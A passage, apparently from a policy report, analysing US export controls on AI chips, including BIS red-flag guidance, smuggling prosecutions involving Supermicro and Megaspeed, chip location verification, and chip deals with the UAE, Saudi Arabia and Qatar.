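2. A company in the British Virgin Islands owns the buyer. The server maker has to find out who is behind it, because BIS would require a license for a sale to a company with a Chinese ultimate parent, whatever the server maker believed. The buyer names a Singaporean investor but refuses to provide the share register.
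3. The delivery address is a freight forwarder's warehouse. The server maker asks where the servers will be installed, then gets the data center to confirm in writing that it has a contract with the buyer.
4. The data center has 1.5 megawatts to spare. At 10 kilowatts each, 400 servers need 4 megawatts, so only 150 of them could run. The buyer says a second hall will open in December. The server maker could inspect the site, ship 150 servers now and hold the rest until the power is on.
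5. The buyer says that a third of the computing power will go to a Chinese video company. This does not require a license by itself, but the server maker should ask what models the company will train and get a written assurance that they are not for weapons or military intelligence.

Because the buyer has explained everything except who owns it, the server maker should refuse the order or take the question to BIS. If a sales manager instead writes "don't push them on the share register" and the servers turn up in Shenzhen, prosecutors could use that email to argue that the company chose not to find out who owned the buyer.

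### The smuggling cases

Some of the buyers in the American prosecutions would have matched red flags on this list. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals in California with illegally exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Their company, ALX Solutions, was founded soon after the October 2022 controls and often shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.

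Fortune (2025) reported that federal agents arrested four men in November 2025 over a network that allegedly sent chips from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China. Prosecutors said that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China and that investigators stopped ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. The men allegedly bought through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which did no real estate business. The company's name should have prompted questions about its line of business.

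A month later the department announced guilty pleas from a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Others in the network allegedly covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

In one case the checks seem to have worked. Three people allegedly used the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers for about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips. The Daily Signal reports that the purchases appeared to fall through by February 2024 and that Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro tipped off law enforcement. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia as saying this proved its due diligence "works well". The case does show that the process caught these buyers more than a year before BIS published its list, but not how many others got through.

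In the largest case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The company claimed to be the end user, but a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* identifies the manufacturer as Supermicro and says those shipments included B200s, a Blackwell chip, as well as H200s.

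The department did not say how many chips were in the servers. If each server held eight chips and cost between $250,000 and $500,000, $510 million would have bought roughly 1,000 to 2,000 servers containing 8,000 to 16,000 chips.

David Sacks had argued in June 2025 that smuggling on this scale was easy to detect, because server racks are eight feet tall, weigh two tons, and can be counted by a visitor. Prosecutors say the defendants got around this check by staging thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, then tried to reuse some of them in a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas, which an auditor would have had to switch on to identify as fakes.

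The alleged scheme also had help inside the seller, Supermicro, where one defendant, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, was a co-founder and board member. BIS wrote its list for companies that want to know where their chips go, and it is of little help when a senior executive deceives the compliance staff, as alleged here. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro is not a defendant and has said that the men violated its policies.

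BIS's largest penalties of the period were for technology other than AI chips. They included the $140 million resolution over chip-design software and the roughly $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in February 2026 over chipmaking machines that reached a Chinese manufacturer through South Korea. As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have announced a comparable penalty against a seller that overlooked the diversion of AI chips.

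### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, quickly became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. It had split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, in 2023. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation from October 2025, says Megaspeed bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that Washington had sanctioned for aiding the Chinese military.

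Several warning signs were visible before most of these purchases:

- Megaspeed was a gaming company's offshoot with no known history of buying advanced chips.
- Its ownership had moved from 7Road to a British Virgin Islands company, and then in November 2023 to a Singaporean shell company. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner four days after that last change, according to Thairath Online.
- It had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, about one 350th of what it went on to spend on chips.

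BIS's recommended checks would have caught only some of this. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) notes that the company's legal entity dated from 2015, when it was called 7Road International. Checking its date of incorporation would therefore have been reassuring. The company's finances were perhaps the strangest thing about it, but none of the eleven red flags concerns a buyer who cannot explain how it will pay.

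The list also came too late for most of Megaspeed's purchases. The company made them in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. BIS published the guidance on May 13. The rush was an ambiguous sign, because an honest data center company also had good reason to buy before the caps took effect. Even before the list, sellers had a duty under older guidance to ask about suspicious circumstances.

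Bloomberg later found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The missing chips could have been in China or in storage. In Malaysia, U.S. workers had found some of Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at a technology park, The New York Times reported in *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Unopened boxes are also a warning sign, although those chips were still at the park.

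On December 8, 2026, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman accused of helping divert servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Prosecutors say one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Shao is a fugitive and faces up to 30 years in prison, according to Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026).

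The indictment suggests that compliance checks worked at first but later failed. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), the server maker put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, and a broker told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass its checks. Liaw then allegedly asked the broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, which would have looked much safer because Japan is a close ally. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls.

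Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to the same article. Yet when the Times published its investigation that October, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules, according to *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026).

AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that internal Megaspeed records reviewed by Reuters show $13.3 billion in contracts. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that this total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions. Some of the contracts were between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so the total is not an estimate of smuggled chips. A Singapore unit of Alibaba also agreed to use computing capacity through 2028, which may have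 been an ordinary rental.

### Jensen Huang's resignation

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs that advanced chips may be diverted. Some concern the customer, such as a company that began buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 export controls or has little or no online presence. Others concern the destination, such as a data center that can't confirm it has the power, cooling, and space to run the chips. The guidance advises companies to investigate these signs before going ahead with a sale.

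Nvidia's board first rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return, then reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump intervened, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Trump said the attorney general had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but that Nvidia should continue its internal investigation of export compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). In early December, Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. The indictment unsealed days later alleges that others diverted them on Megaspeed's behalf. It does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing.

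Nobody has publicly shown that the relationship influenced Nvidia's decisions about Megaspeed. But it was a serious conflict of interest, and BIS's red flags cover only the customer.

### How many chips reached China

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from press reports and other indirect evidence, and the known cases could be most of the trade or a small part of it.

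The Financial Times concluded in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. It based this estimate on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. The estimate is a minimum for one period, so it can't be compared directly with the CNAS figure.

If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low for 2025, because one network would have moved about that many chips in three weeks. This does not confirm the median, and the weeks before the compliance date may have been unusually busy. Chinese procurement records also show that blacklisted universities obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*), but it is easier to tell from such records who had chips than how many arrived.

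### Finding the chips without trusting the paperwork

BIS has few people to check what buyers tell sellers. When CNAS published its report, the bureau had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia. In January 2026, Congress raised the bureau's yearly budget from $191 million to about $235 million, but that money covers every kind of controlled good. The new budget is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in those three weeks of 2025.

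One proposed remedy is to have the chips report where they are. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location verification on exported AI chips. The simplest version measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a chip answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it can be at most

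200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometers

away. The division by two is for the return journey. A chip in Johor could pass this test. A chip in Hangzhou, more than 3,500 kilometers away, would need at least 35 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away but could not make it seem closer. Each chip would also need a secret key, so that another machine in Johor could not answer in its place.

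A location check would have exposed the dummy servers, which could not have replied to it. The main objections are that new functions in a chip create new weaknesses for hackers to exploit, and that foreign customers may not trust hardware that reports its location to Washington. Nvidia has argued strongly against built-in "kill switches" and backdoors, but a kill switch would disable a chip, while a location check only has to time a reply. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional location software for customers.

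A harder problem is that smugglers can disconnect a chip from the internet. A chip that stopped responding to location checks would then warrant an inspection. That would still require inspectors, but they would know where to start. Location checks also don't prevent Chinese customers from renting chips that stay in Johor.

The other main proposal is to require licenses for shipments to countries where diversion is common. In July 2025 the administration was reportedly drafting such a rule for Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS adopted a license requirement for five countries in November 2026. Licensing lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave, when it has the most influence over what the seller and buyer disclose. But licensing also delays honest buyers in those countries, and smugglers can move to a country not on the list, much as the defendants allegedly turned to a Japanese company.

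Licensing also relies on much of the same paperwork. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly had false documents ready for the manufacturer and would presumably have sent them to BIS as well. Unlike any single seller, BIS could compare applications from different sellers and notice that one small company was ordering from all of them, but it would need enough staff to read the applications. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. This puts inspectors where the chips leave for China, but they are unlikely to find chips in unmarked boxes unless they open them.

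## Chip deals with individual governments

The 2023 controls already required a US license to export powerful AI chips to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar, which gave Washington leverage in negotiations with them. After May 2025, the Trump administration offered these governments license approvals in return for investment in the United States and promises about security. The resulting deals settled matters that the AI Diffusion Rule would have handled through caps on chip exports to each country.

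### Where Washington had something to trade

Suppose that in late 2025 two companies without Chinese owners each wanted 35,000 Nvidia chips, one for Abu Dhabi and one for Kuala Lumpur. The first needed a license, so BIS could make it wait until its government agreed to terms. The second could in practice buy the chips without a license, because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement in Malaysia, so Washington could not offer approval in exchange for terms there.

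The AI Diffusion Rule would have given Washington leverage over most of the world because it offered to double the chip cap for any middle-tier country whose government gave security assurances. When Commerce abandoned the rule, it kept its bargaining power over the Gulf but lost much of it in Southeast Asia, where many of the known smuggling routes ran. Officials later drafted rules that would have tied large chip exports to agreements between governments.

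Middle East AI News' *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed* describes a White House policy that any easing of export controls for the Gulf had to come with Gulf investment in the United States. An investment pledge is easier to defend legally than Nvidia's promise to share its H20 revenue, because the money goes to American projects rather than the Treasury, but a government waiting for chips may see little difference between the two conditions.

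### What Saudi Arabia and the UAE agreed to in May 2025

President Trump was in Riyadh on May 13, 2025, the date on Commerce's web page announcing the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit lists $600 billion in Saudi investment commitments, including $20 billion from the Saudi company DataVolt for AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States. DataVolt, Google, Oracle, AMD and two other companies also committed $80 billion to technology in both countries. The fact sheet contains no promise to approve chip exports.

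Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 of its GB300 Blackwell chips to Humain, a new AI company backed by the Saudi government, followed by several hundred thousand more chips over five years. Nvidia still needed licenses to send any of them.

Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for a 10-square-mile campus of AI data centers. It would have 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company backed by the Emirati state, would build the campus and operate it with American partners. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), the UAE's ambassador to Washington named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco among the companies involved and said 200 megawatts were planned for 2026.

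A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. Excluding power for cooling, the first gigawatt could run about 500,000 chips, and the whole campus about 2.5 million.

American officials did not publish the number of chips in the deal. They also did not indicate which chips it covered, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year starting in 2025, the Arab Times reported. In the draft that Reuters described, 100,000 of these a year would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE, such as Microsoft and Oracle.

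The Commerce text is compatible with that split. It reserves the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers", which could include G42. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more simply that American companies would operate the data centers.

G42's reported share was large by the standards of the AI Diffusion Rule. At 36,000 TPP for each Blackwell chip, one year's supply would come to

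100,000 × 36,000 = 3.6 billion TPP

which is more than four times what the rule would have let an ordinary middle-tier country receive through 2027. Two years' supply would also have exceeded the 5.064 billion TPP allowance for data center owners that passed a security review. The American companies' share is harder to compare, because the rule would have limited them by a percentage of their worldwide computing power.

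In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Abu Dhabi visit. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. Under the Commerce text, the two governments would work together to check who uses the campus's computing power.

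Besides offering chips, Washington would work with the UAE to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). Under the framework, the two governments would also set up a joint working group within 30 days. None of these published texts explains how a cloud provider gets approval or what happens if the UAE falls behind on its investments.

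### What Washington licensed and what arrived

Chips were slow to follow the deal. *UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal* (Combs, 2025) reported that the two governments were still trying in July 2025 to get shipments moving. American cloud companies fared better than Gulf ones. Microsoft said it had received licenses in September to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 more A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to the UAE. It had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under earlier licenses.

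The US Department of Commerce announced approvals for Gulf companies on November 19, 2025, during a visit to the United States by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. The department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement is unclear about whether this was a combined limit, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported that each company could buy 35,000. KFGO valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion. The American Bazaar described the decision as a reversal because the US had previously opposed direct exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf.

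The approval came with a larger deal. Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, and the two countries signed an AI memorandum, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the crown prince's visit. They also signed a separate AI partnership that includes "the supply of advanced semiconductors", according to the State Department, quoted in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025). The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), a think tank, wrote that such lofty wording could look like "agreements to make agreements", but counted the chip approvals among the concrete results.

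The approvals were small compared with the companies' plans. Humain said the same day that it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and its approval for 35,000 covered about 6 percent of them. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, a seventh of the capacity of the 500-megawatt data center Humain was planning with Elon Musk's xAI. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, nevertheless wrote that it had received "the full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. By approving a modest number first, the US government kept most of its leverage for later.

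| Country | Announced or reported | Authorized | Known deliveries by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UAE | A 5-gigawatt campus; up to 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, according to Reuters | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 in November 2025; license-free sales to named buyers since July 2026 | No published total; Microsoft reported the equivalent of 21,500 A100s by late 2025 |
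| Saudi Arabia | Humain's plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain in November 2025 | No published total |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Commerce agreed in November 2026 to authorize that number | None reported |

As far as is publicly known, neither Washington nor the Gulf governments have given a total for deliveries. In October 2026, Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's plans in the region "have not changed" despite the conflict with Iran (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Her statement describes intentions and would be consistent with either heavy or light shipments. A month later, Hancock (2026) warned in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the turmoil at Nvidia after Jensen Huang's resignation could complicate the plans of a region that had bet heavily on the company.

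### The UAE's approved buyers

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the UAE's most important buyers. Its new rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three kinds of recipients in the country receive AI chips license-free:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
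- G42 and Core42, another Emirati AI company
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The company or agency that ultimately receives the chips must be on the list, and so must every end user. The rule does not limit how many chips they can buy. Microsoft could therefore send 50,000 GB300s to its own data center in Abu Dhabi without applying to BIS, while an Emirati bank would still need a license for 500 H100s. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* corrects some press coverage that described AI hardware as license-free for the UAE in general.

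Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an "entity-specific approval framework". BIS expects the whole rule to reduce license applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover thousands of chips.

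BIS used an unusual legal method to keep the controls in place for everyone else. It moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026) says no Arab country had joined that group before. Under the enforcement policy BIS had followed since May 2025, the move would have freed every buyer in the UAE without Chinese ties from the license requirement. To prevent this, BIS added the UAE by name to the license requirement for the less powerful 3A090.b chips and announced that it would keep enforcing the worldwide requirement there for the most powerful chips.

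That worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had promised not to enforce it, but in July 2026 was using it to control chips in a country that was no longer in any of the 2023 controls' country groups.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives a later notice, and the two companies have to become US companies by then or apply to stay on the list. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) describes this as nine months in which G42 can buy without limit while it becomes American. BIS doesn't say in the rule what would make an Emirati company American. The same Emirati owners could remain in control if G42 only had to register a parent company in Delaware, while a requirement to sell a majority stake to Americans would change the ownership much more.

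The new status was partly a reward for military help. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the US military campaign against Iran. It also says the UAE reaffirmed its promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also links the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's strategy toward Iran. The Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) presents the chips outright as a reward for backing the war.

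### Qatar and other partners

Qatar waited longer for a chip deal. Trump announced an economic partnership with it in May 2025, but the U.S. Department of Commerce did not announce a chip deal until November 23, 2026, four days after it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives more detailed figures than the May 2025 UAE announcement. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term the department now uses for AI.) Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies operate in Qatar.

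American companies get two-thirds of the Qatari chips, compared with four-fifths in the reported draft for the UAE. The Qatar deal also sets security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS is to monitor these requirements. Commerce has not specified which chips count as "advanced", which matters because 100,000 H200s have less than half the TPP of 100,000 Blackwell chips.

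Washington didn't need an agreement like this with every partner. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Israel had been exempt from the 2023 country controls, so companies there could plan large purchases without first negotiating a national quota. In August 2026, the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). But most close allies did not need chip licenses in practice, so the program probably had little effect on their access to Nvidia's products.

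### The American AI Exports Program

The administration also wanted to promote American AI in countries where it had no special deal. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Consortia of companies would each offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data tools, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, American officials would present the chosen packages abroad.

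The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, accepted proposals from April 1 to June 30, 2026, as announced in its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). It received 78 proposals, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By mid-November, Commerce had chosen 33 consortia and renamed the effort the American SI Exports Program. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies, because some lead several consortia.

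IANS points out that being chosen gives a consortium government support but not an export contract. The support includes faster export license reviews and priority access to federal credit, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. A faster review could save months on a chip sale to Saudi Arabia, but it would normally make no difference on one to Brazil, because BIS was not enforcing a license requirement for most buyers there during the application period.

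Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the program as economic statecraft and warn against simply approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The choice of companies gives this warning some support, since the lead companies include Microsoft and IBM, which already sell around the world. Salesforce is also participating, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Federal credit could still make deals possible with governments that cannot pay for a data center up front.

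As of early December 2026, no completed sale under the program appears to be public, but only weeks after the selection, it was too soon to expect many. On November 30, Commerce also opened a second route for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the technology the buyer wants. This may be more useful than a complete package to buyers who already have a data center or prefer their own AI models.

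### Arguments for making deals

Supporters of the deals can argue that they are quick. BIS took eighteen months to publish a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, and by then Commerce had already approved sales to G42 and Humain. But deals can also be slow. G42 waited six months for its November approval, and Qatar waited eighteen for its agreement. The AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap would have let the UAE receive

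790 million ÷ 36,000 = about 22,000 Blackwell chips

through 2027 without any agreement between governments. That is fewer than the 35,000 that Commerce approved for G42, but companies would have known the limit from the start.

A deal can also include conditions that would be impractical in a general rule. BIS could hardly require every foreign data center company to become American, but it could demand this of G42, which wanted enormous numbers of chips and had the backing of a government willing to negotiate. BIS can also end G42's special status without changing the rules for other buyers, such as a bank in Dubai. But the condition will achieve little if officials renew the approval in April 2027 regardless of what G42 has done.

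The broader argument is about market share. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes a "compute marathon" between the United States and China, led by whichever country has the most computing power. It argues that the United States needs AI infrastructure partnerships abroad to stay ahead and that the Gulf has become the main place for them. David Sacks similarly argued for selling American chips widely before Huawei could take the market.

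Huawei's failure to win Gulf customers after the May 2025 deals fits the argument, but the company's chip shortage could also explain it. The argument would be stronger if a Gulf buyer had turned down a serious Chinese offer because of its agreement with Washington.

### Objections to the deals

The public cannot judge the security terms because the US government has not published them in full. When Commerce approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests some details were still unsettled. The Middle East Institute, which supports the partnerships, wanted Commerce to publicize the requirements.

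Governments have a fair reason to keep some details secret, such as inspection dates, which would help smugglers. That doesn't explain why Commerce could not say how often inspections take place or whether cloud customers must disclose their owners. Disclosure has improved somewhat. The July 2026 rule names the approved buyers, and the Qatar announcement gives numerical limits.

Another objection is that the deals treat similar countries differently. The AI Diffusion Rule put the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in the same tier. By early December 2026, buyers on the UAE's list faced no numerical limit, Qatar had a ceiling of 300,000 chips, and the known approval for Saudi Arabia's national AI company was for 35,000. Investment alone does not explain these differences. The White House put the UAE's pledge at $1.4 trillion and Qatar's economic partnership at $1.2 trillion, while Saudi Arabia had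 promised almost $1 trillion.

BIS can justify offering different terms by pointing to real differences between countries. The July rule cites the UAE's military cooperation and its system for controlling sensitive exports, and BIS keeps an export control officer there. But another country cannot easily tell how much cooperation would qualify it for the same treatment. Commerce had objected to the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers, but the deals replaced them with a ranking that countries have to infer from the terms others receive.

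Egypt shows how a government with less money can bargain. It needed licenses under the 2023 controls and could not match the Gulf states' investment pledges, but Huawei's bid to build Egypt's data centers prompted the State Department to assemble an American counteroffer. Other governments may reasonably conclude that inviting a Chinese bid gets the US government's attention.

Country-by-country bargaining also creates more room for conflicts of interest. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who leads the UAE's AI council, chairs G42 and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. In September 2025, The New York Times reported on a $2 billion MGX investment that used a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company connected to the Trump family. The plan to use the currency became public about two weeks before the UAE chip agreement. The Times said it had no evidence that anyone explicitly offered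 one deal in return for the other.

The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that, shortly before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial for $500 million. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Six months later, BIS gave G42 license-free access to chips and said it intended to review applications involving MGX favorably.

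The timing doesn't prove that the payments influenced the chip decisions, and the UAE's role in the Iran war is another possible explanation for the July rule. But an official who sets terms for one named company has more opportunity to favor it than an official who applies a published cap. A general rule would reduce that opportunity but not remove it, because companies also lobby over the wording of rules.

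Some critics fear that chips or computing power from the Gulf will end up serving China. UAE Preferred, a website that promotes the country's ties with the United States, replies that American companies' direct involvement protects the chips. G42 also has a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which Middle East AI News says follows Commerce guidelines.

A few very large data centers are easier to inspect than hundreds of small resellers, and there appears to be no public American case alleging that G42 or Humain diverted chips bought under the November 2025 approvals. The charges against Supermicro's co-founder suggest, however, that an American company's participation protects against diversion less than it might seem to.

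Mattone reports a related worry that Beijing could rent the UAE's computing power. Guards at the campus gate cannot prevent this, because a Chinese customer could connect remotely. Preventing it depends on whether the campus's operators identify the companies behind their customers and whether BIS enforces the limits on remote access it adopted in November 2026.

The deals also put valuable computing power outside the United States. Matching investment is meant to offset this, with at least a gigawatt of Emirati-backed capacity promised in America for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) cites Emirati investments in American data centers, energy systems and chip factories. But some of that money may pay for projects that other investors would have financed. And if American data centers are short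 of electricity more than money, Emirati funding will not quickly produce another gigawatt.

The Gulf data centers are also at risk of physical attack. A photograph published by the Hindustan Times shows smoke rising from the port of Jebel Ali after a strike on Dubai in March 2026. An American company cannot quickly move 100,000 chips to another country during a war, though it can move its software.

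A deal covers only the country that signs it, however good its terms. The Gulf agreements did not cover Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore, where defendants in the smuggling cases allegedly bought or routed chips and where Washington had few approvals to withhold.

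## The November 2026 rule that formally rescinded and replaced it

On November 19, 2026, BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (91 FR 74970), which removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. The new rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, and restricts renting chips to Chinese companies.

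### The drafts of 2026

Commerce had tried a broader replacement first. On February 26, 2026, BIS sent the White House the draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation". In early March, Reuters reported that officials were considering making exports of 200,000 chips or more conditional on security guarantees or foreign investment in American data centers. That would have turned the terms of the Gulf deals into a general policy. It would also have required buyers worldwide to get Washington's permission again, which would have been awkward for an administration that had called the AI Diffusion Rule "overly complex". Commerce withdrew the draft the same month.

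By August, reporters were describing a narrower plan. The rule that BIS published in November leaves most countries alone and concentrates on Chinese companies that rent chips and on countries where BIS thinks diversion is likely. The focus on diversion dates back to at least July 2025, when officials had reportedly drafted a license requirement for Malaysia and Thailand.

BIS released the text on November 16, a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the Megaspeed affair. News reports such as *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) described the two events together. The resignation may have hurried publication, but it can hardly explain the contents, which run to 132 pages and follow a plan the press had already reported in August.

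The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the National Security Council and the Treasury with both ordering the rule and writing it. This is odd, because agencies normally present their rules as their own work. Whatever the reason for the wording, it fits the view that Commerce spent eighteen months without a settled idea of what should replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

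BIS skipped advance notice and comment, as it had in January 2025, but is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. It gave some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old terms. Under Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" when referring to the same chips.

### What BIS removed, restored and kept

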